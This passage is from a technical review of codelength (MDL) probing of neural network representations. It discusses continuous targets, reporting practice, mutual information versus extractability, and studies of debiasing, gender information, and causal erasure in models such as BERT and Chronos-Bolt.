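Sun and colleagues make that correction only in a second measure, an estimate of how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the label. With one contradicting passage, the typical reduction was 19.8% for feature ablation, 16.5% for MechLight and about 9% for the other two methods. With two passages, MechLight had the largest reduction, 24.9%. The codelengths showed similar trends. In separate tests, all the methods became less accurate in long passages, and they favoured one position when there were two passages.

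Codelength is the safer of the two measures. The other measure is the entropy of the labels of each example's five nearest neighbours. The labels of five neighbours rarely split as evenly as those of the whole dataset, so even meaningless scores appear informative. With balanced labels, pure noise would reduce this entropy by about 17% on average. The 9% reported for the weaker methods is below that level, which makes the percentages even harder to interpret. An online codelength does not have this bias, because noise cannot, on average, give a shorter code than the label frequencies alone.

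### Time series and speech

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* applies the online code to the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt, using pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz as inputs. Linear probes at five points in the decoder, the half of the network that produces the forecast, classify frequencies as lower or higher in seven two-way tasks. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the shortest code.

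Space saving was close to 1 after each of the four decoder blocks and clearly lower after the output layer, especially for low frequencies. Accuracy at the output layer ranged from 86% to 99.5% across the tasks. Splitting accuracy by frequency revealed poor results at some isolated frequencies, including 32, 160 and 224 Hz, that the total codelength had hidden. Chronos-Bolt divides its input into patches of 16 samples, and a wave at any multiple of 32 Hz looks identical in every patch. This doesn't fully explain the poor results, because accuracy was also low at 112 Hz, which is not a multiple of 32, but not at 96 Hz, which is. A researcher can split codelength in the same way by adding up the bits separately for each kind of example.

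Recent layer studies also use ordinary probes and vary their size as a check. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) follows two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, through training. With an MLP probe, the best layer for recognising speech sounds moved from layer 5 after 250,000 updates to layer 9 after 500,000. A linear probe gave the same best layers. Mean F1 in layers 10 to 12 rose from 0.61 to 0.74 with the MLP and from 0.56 to 0.72 with the linear probe. Because the linear probe shows the same shift, the MLP's hidden layer can't be the cause. A codelength would add information about how many labels each probe needed, which this comparison does not measure.

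### Targets that are not categories

The standard formulation needs a fixed set of classes, because the uniform code uses log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Nikoulina and colleagues could not apply it to a probe that predicts the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree, so they measured phrase types instead.

The simplest solution is to divide a continuous quantity into bands, as in the Chronos study. But examples near a boundary are hard to classify even if the representation is accurate. In most of the Chronos tasks, accuracy dropped for examples near the boundary.

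Alice can also send a number directly if she and Bob agree on a precision ε. When the probe outputs a probability density p(y | x), a label takes about −log₂(p(y | x) ε) bits. If the probe's errors follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the probe has learned that σ, the average is

log₂(σ √(2πe) / ε), or about log₂(4.13 σ / ε).

Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 100 and the probe reduces the error to 10. At a precision of ε = 1, the code length falls from 8.7 to 5.4 bits per label, a compression ratio of 1.6. At ε = 0.01, it falls from 15.3 to 12.0 bits, a ratio of 1.3. The reduction is 3.3 bits in both cases. Results for continuous targets should therefore be reported as the reduction in bits per label, because the compression ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of precision.

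*How Much is Left?* (2026) is an example of a study that could use this code. Its probes predict how many tokens a language model has yet to write. They are linear, to limit what the probe can compute on its own, and minimise squared error. The baseline always predicts the median. Since the target is a whole number of tokens, ε = 1 is a natural choice. Predicting a probability distribution over the remaining length would turn the same experiment into an online code.

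Structured targets are easier to handle when they can be split into a series of choices. For a grammatical tree, a probe can choose each word's head from the m candidates in its sentence, and the uniform code uses log₂ m bits for that word. For text, a probe can predict one token after another. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) does this to test how much of a 512-token passage a compressed representation preserves. It trains a 158-million-parameter decoder to reconstruct the passage and reports 1 − L/L₀, where L is the decoder's loss and L₀ is the loss of a uniform guess over 128,256 tokens.

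That ratio has the same form as space saving, but it uses only the trained decoder's loss on new passages and leaves out the bits needed to learn the decoder. The baseline of about 17 bits per token is also extremely weak, because a decoder that has learned ordinary English needs far fewer bits even without the representation. The same decoder trained without the representation would be the baseline equivalent to the label-frequency code.

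### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to recompute the baselines and repeat the run from the following details:

1. The number of labels n, the number of classes K and the share of each class, for the exact data that Alice sends.
2. The codelength in bits, with the size of a kilobit, and the formula for any ratio.
3. The uniform and label-frequency codelengths.
4. The code. For the online code, give the block boundaries and say how the first block counts. For the variational code, name the prior.
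5. The probe's architecture, optimiser and learning rate, and how the settings were chosen.
6. The stopping rule, and whether it uses labels that Bob does not have.
7. The model and layer, whether the representations stay frozen, and any pooling or rescaling of the vectors.
8. The number of random seeds and shuffles, whether all representations share them, and the spread of the results.
9. The codelengths for layer 0, for the untrained copies and for any control task, each in full and not only as a difference.
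10. The final probe's accuracy and held-out loss, and the loss for each block, from which readers can draw the loss-data curve themselves.

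## Deciding what a short codelength lets you conclude

Codelength directly measures how easily a property can be extracted from the representations. A short codelength is weaker evidence that the representations contain the property, or that the network uses it, than that the property is easy to extract.

| Claim | Short codelength | Long codelength |
|---|---|---|
| The representations contain the property | Supports the claim if the code beats the label-frequency code | Does not rule it out |
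| The property is easy to extract | Supports the claim for the tested probe and number of labels | Counts against it if the probe trained well |
| The network uses the property | Makes the claim more plausible in some settings | Does not rule it out |

### Whether the property is present

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between representation and label, H(y) − H(y | x). No probe can save more bits per label than this on average, compared with a code based only on label frequencies, so the probe with the lowest loss on new data gives the closest estimate. They therefore recommend always using the best-performing probe, however complex. They also reject the question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe merely learned the task, because a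 probe can learn to predict the labels only if the representation contains information about them.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that probes should be allowed to memorise, because knowing a language includes having memorised its words. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly. Codelength is a compromise, since the probe can memorise but the bits needed to do so are included in the total.

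Under the same theory, mutual information is a poor way to compare layers, because processing cannot add information. If BERT gives a different vector to every word in every context, the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, so the two carry the same information about the labels. A perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine their labels, which is a fact about language. It would give the same result for any network that preserves the sentence, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, but do not attempt a definition themselves. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* mentions such paradoxical results before turning to Bayesian evidence.

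Their experiments show that an estimate of mutual information from limited data also depends on how easily the probe can learn. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which ignores context, and for each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. By their own argument, BERT cannot carry less information about parts of speech than fastText does. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the label entropy. They attribute these impossible values to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

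### An encrypted message

An example with encryption shows how the two views differ. Suppose there are 10,000 different film reviews of equal length, half positive and half negative, and the text always determines the label. Consider three representations of these reviews. The first is the plain text. The second is the text after a strong cipher has encrypted each whole review with the same secret key. In the third, each review is encrypted with its own random key, which is as long as the review and which nobody keeps.

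| Representation | Mutual information, bits per label | Codelength with an ordinary probe, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 2,000 |
| Encrypted with one fixed key | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Encrypted with discarded random keys | 0 | about 10,000 |

Mutual information correctly shows whether the labels are present, since anyone with the fixed key can read every label, but no one can recover labels whose keys were discarded. However, it is the same for the plain text and the fixed-key version, although only the plain text would help someone train a classifier. Codelength distinguishes those two but is the same for both encrypted versions, so a researcher who took 10,000 bits as proof that the labels were absent would be wrong about the fixed-key version.

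The fixed-key version also has a short rule linking the encrypted reviews to their labels, but ordinary probe training will not find it. If Alice and Bob agree on the cipher beforehand and Alice knows the 128-bit key, she can send the key and then use the code for plain text, for a total of 2,128 bits. A measured codelength therefore depends on both how long a rule is and how easily training finds it.

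### Whether extractability predicts behaviour

Probes find rich linguistic structure in pretrained models, but the same models often rely on superficial shortcuts after fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that whether a model uses a feature depends on how extractable the feature is before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. In their setting, a target feature determines the label and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. Training examples with only the spurious feature are evidence against using it as a shortcut.

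A probe measures the target feature's codelength by separating examples with both features from examples with only the spurious one, since these differ only in the target. It measures the spurious feature's codelength by separating examples with only the spurious feature from examples with neither. The ratio of the spurious feature's codelength to the target's is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

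Lovering and colleagues found that this ratio helped predict which feature BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 would use. When the target feature was relatively easy to extract, the models needed less evidence to prefer it. In a summary of the work, Lovering notes that the study did not establish causation, and suggests changing extractability through extra training before fine-tuning.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measurement to GPT-2 models that learn from rewards. In its toxicity tasks, the ratio, averaged over five seeds, ranged from 0.29 to 3.42 and correlated with reward. The researchers computed codelengths only for the smaller GPT-2 model because they lacked the hardware to do so for GPT-2 large.

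*Sometimes less is more* (2026) similarly distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the correct label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it). Availability has no single mathematical definition. Earlier work has measured it by the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, or by how well a linear probe can read the feature before training. Codelength is another candidate, and Marty and colleagues use a related trade-off to predict when networks will rely on spurious features.

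A probe and a fine-tuned model may still favour different features. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trains classifiers on data where two features both predict the label, then tests which feature the classifiers follow when the two predict different labels. Feature strengths estimated with probes correlated only weakly with those estimated by fine-tuning. The post does not use codelength, but its result is a reason to test behaviour directly.

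### Gender in fine-tuned classifiers

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) compared how easily gender could be read from a model's representations, measured by compression, with how biased the model's behaviour was. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original training data or a version meant to reduce gender bias. They then froze each fine-tuned network and trained a new classification layer on the original data.

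The table uses one of their bias measures. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model correctly identified women than men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A value of zero means the two have no linear relation.

| Training data | Gender compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
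| Genders balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Genders balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples reduced the measured bias most, but compression hardly changed, and most of the bias returned with the new classification layer. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial. When they froze a pretrained RoBERTa and trained only a classification layer on the balanced data, bias was only 0.15, even though the representations could not have changed. Compression therefore indicates what information a new classifier could use, which the current classifier may ignore.

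How closely compression tracks bias depends on the task and the measure. In the occupation task, compression explained at most 35% of the variance in any bias measure before retraining and at most 57% afterwards. Retraining did not restore every kind of bias. The model trained with dropped examples scored 1.32 after retraining on a measure that compares the true occupations of men and women who receive the same prediction, compared with 9.70 for the model trained on the original data.

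The link was much stronger in coreference, where the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. Before retraining, compression explained 78% to 84% of the variance in seven bias measures, but no more than 22% in the three measures that correlate gaps with the share of women in each occupation.

Compression can also be high without any training. An untrained RoBERTa baseline compressed the gender labels in the biographies by a factor of 5.61, compared with 4.12 after ordinary fine-tuning, probably because biographies contain gendered pronouns, which even random layers pass on. A compression of 4.12 therefore does not show that the model learned to associate gender with occupation.

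### When debiasing makes a shortcut easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied shortcuts that models use when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Debiasing methods train a weak model to capture this shortcut, then use its predictions to reduce the main model's reliance on the shortcut.

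Mendelson and Belinkov used linear probes and the online code to measure how easily they could extract word overlap from BERT. Half of the probing examples had the overlap, so the uniform code was a fair baseline. On MNLI, compression was 1.9 for the pretrained model, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6 to 4.9 after debiasing. Debiasing also raised accuracy on test pairs where relying on overlap gives the wrong answer, from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%. The debiased models relied less on word overlap, yet it was easier to extract from their representations.

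Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. For negation words on MNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level by the usual two-sided test. Mendelson and Belinkov got better evidence by varying the strength of one debiasing method. As they increased it in steps, the compression of word overlap also increased. Debiasing barely changed how easily nine general linguistic properties could be extracted, so it did not simply make everything easier to extract.

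Some models did not follow the pattern. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two debiased models had compressions of 4.1 and 4.2 for word overlap, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary model, although both were more accurate on the difficult pairs. On MNLI, negation words became easier to extract from some models whose accuracy on difficult examples did not improve.

These findings are compatible with those of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning to predict what a model would learn, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov measured it afterwards. A network that has learned to discount overlapping words may first need to detect the overlap, so the overlap can be highly extractable after training even though the network relies less on that shortcut.

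### Gender in retrieval models

A retrieval model turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 such models from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, and excluded one outlier from the analysis. Compression of gender was 9% to 47% higher in the retrieval models than in the BERT models they started from, and compression of occupation was 19% to 38% higher.

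Gender compression correlated strongly with performance on questions whose answer depends on gender, such as a question about a country's first female prime minister. It did not correlate with performance on questions about people in general or on two widely used collections of search queries. Testing only on a broad benchmark can therefore miss a correlation that appears in queries where the property matters.

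Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then removed gender from the vectors with a linear projection. Performance fell by about five points on the gendered questions and did not change on the neutral ones. This is causal evidence that the models use gender information. But the performance gap between questions about women and questions about men remained the same. They conclude that the gap comes from the queries or the documents, not from gender information in the representations.

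The projection did not remove all the gender information. Gender compression afterwards was 1.4, which they describe as nearly none. If this figure comes from their main probing dataset, where 55% of the labels are male, the probe still saved more than a quarter of the bits. Some of the gap could depend on this remaining information.

### Testing whether information is gone

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) used codelength to test whether a protected attribute, such as gender, had been removed from a network's representations. During training, one classifier learned to predict the attribute, while the rest of the network learned to prevent this and still perform its main task. The researchers then trained new probes on the representations and computed the online codelength on eight datasets.

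The new probes are necessary because a network can defeat the classifier it trained against without removing the information. With one of the loss functions, the network learned to make the classifier choose the wrong class. A new probe could still recover the attribute, because when there are only two classes, a prediction that is always wrong identifies the correct one.

After scrubbing, F1 was close to the level of guessing on several datasets, but the probe still predicted race from tweets with an F1 of 58.2 and gender from biographies with 57.1, compared with 50 for guessing. The codelengths are harder to interpret because the paper does not report the uniform code. One Twitter dataset has about 160,000 training labels for gender, so its uniform code takes about 160 kilobits. The reported codelength rose from 300.5 before any training on the main task to 313.9 after scrubbing. If these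 values are in kilobits, both codes are almost twice as long as the uniform code. Yet the original representations did carry some information about gender, since the probe reached an F1 of 60.9 on them. The codes are most likely this long because the probe was overconfident, and a further increase above the uniform code does not show that more information was removed.

A long codelength can also mean that the probe was too simple, had too few labels or trained badly. Researchers should first check that the same probe gives a short code on the original representations. After removal, they should try several calibrated probes, including nonlinear ones, and compare each result with the label-frequency code. If none gives a shorter code, they can conclude only that these probes, with this many labels, found nothing useful.

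### What compression says about generalisation

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026), Yang and colleagues tested whether the model codelength from the online code predicts how well a whole trained network generalises. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, model codelength correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. The best earlier measure they compared reached 0.72. The relation was similarly strong across 99 networks on CIFAR-100.

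They also prove a bound on test error, but it gives no useful guarantee. Besides the model cost, the bound counts the bits needed to specify which of m + n examples were the m training examples. For a deterministic network with no training errors, the bound allows b errors on n test examples whenever

C(n, b) / C(m + n, b) ≥ (δ/2) × 2^(−2E[R]/δ) / C(m + n, m),

where C counts combinations, E[R] is the expected model cost and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If every test label is wrong, b = n and the left side is 1/C(m + n, m), which always satisfies the condition. The support for the link is therefore the measured correlation, which comes from image classifiers that mostly fitted their training labels well. It does not show that a probe with a low model cost will work on a different kind of data, or that the probed network uses the property.

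### Adding a causal test

Mendelson and Belinkov, citing Belinkov's survey of probing classifiers, warn that a probe's accuracy is not enough. Codelength addresses that problem, but like accuracy it is correlational. A researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, and the network's later layers may never use the information that the probe finds. A causal test changes the representation and measures the effect on the network's output.

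*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (May 2026) combines MDL probing with such a test. Probing showed that the frequency of a sine wave was very easy to extract from all four decoder blocks of Chronos-Bolt. The researchers then used LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label while changing the representations as little as possible. The label was whether the frequency lay in the lower or upper half of the range. They fitted LEACE to one layer at a time, with the earlier erasures already active, so that each step removed the remaining linear information.

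With these erasures in place, the model continued each wave for 512 samples. The researchers compared the strongest frequency in the output with the true one.

| Layers erased | Root-mean-square error, Hz |
|---|---|
| None | 137.71 |
| Output layer only | 134.25 |
| Last decoder block only | 139.92 |
| All four blocks and the output layer | 140.11 |
| Last three blocks and the output layer | 140.75 |
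| For comparison, always predicting zero | 145.06 |

The largest increase in error was small, at 3.04 Hz, though its p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes chance an unlikely explanation. Erasing only the output layer's information reduced the error. The researchers suggest that later layers compensate for some erasures, and that the model also stores frequency in nonlinear forms that LEACE cannot remove.

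The unmodified model shows more clearly why we shouldn't infer that a model uses a property just because a probe can extract it. Linear probes could classify frequencies almost perfectly from its decoder blocks, but the model reproduced frequencies well only up to about 25 Hz, and its output collapsed above 130 Hz. Erasure could add little to its error, which was already close to that of always predicting zero. The erased label was also coarse, so the model could still distinguish frequencies within each half of the range.

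The study compares each erasure only with the unmodified model, so some of the increase could come simply from disturbing the representations. A stronger test would also erase a random direction of the same size, and would measure the codelength again after each erasure, with linear and nonlinear probes, to check what remains. It would include a task that should not depend on the property, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did with their neutral questions. If erasing the property harms only the task that needs it, and erasing a random direction harms neither task, that is good evidence that the network uses the property.
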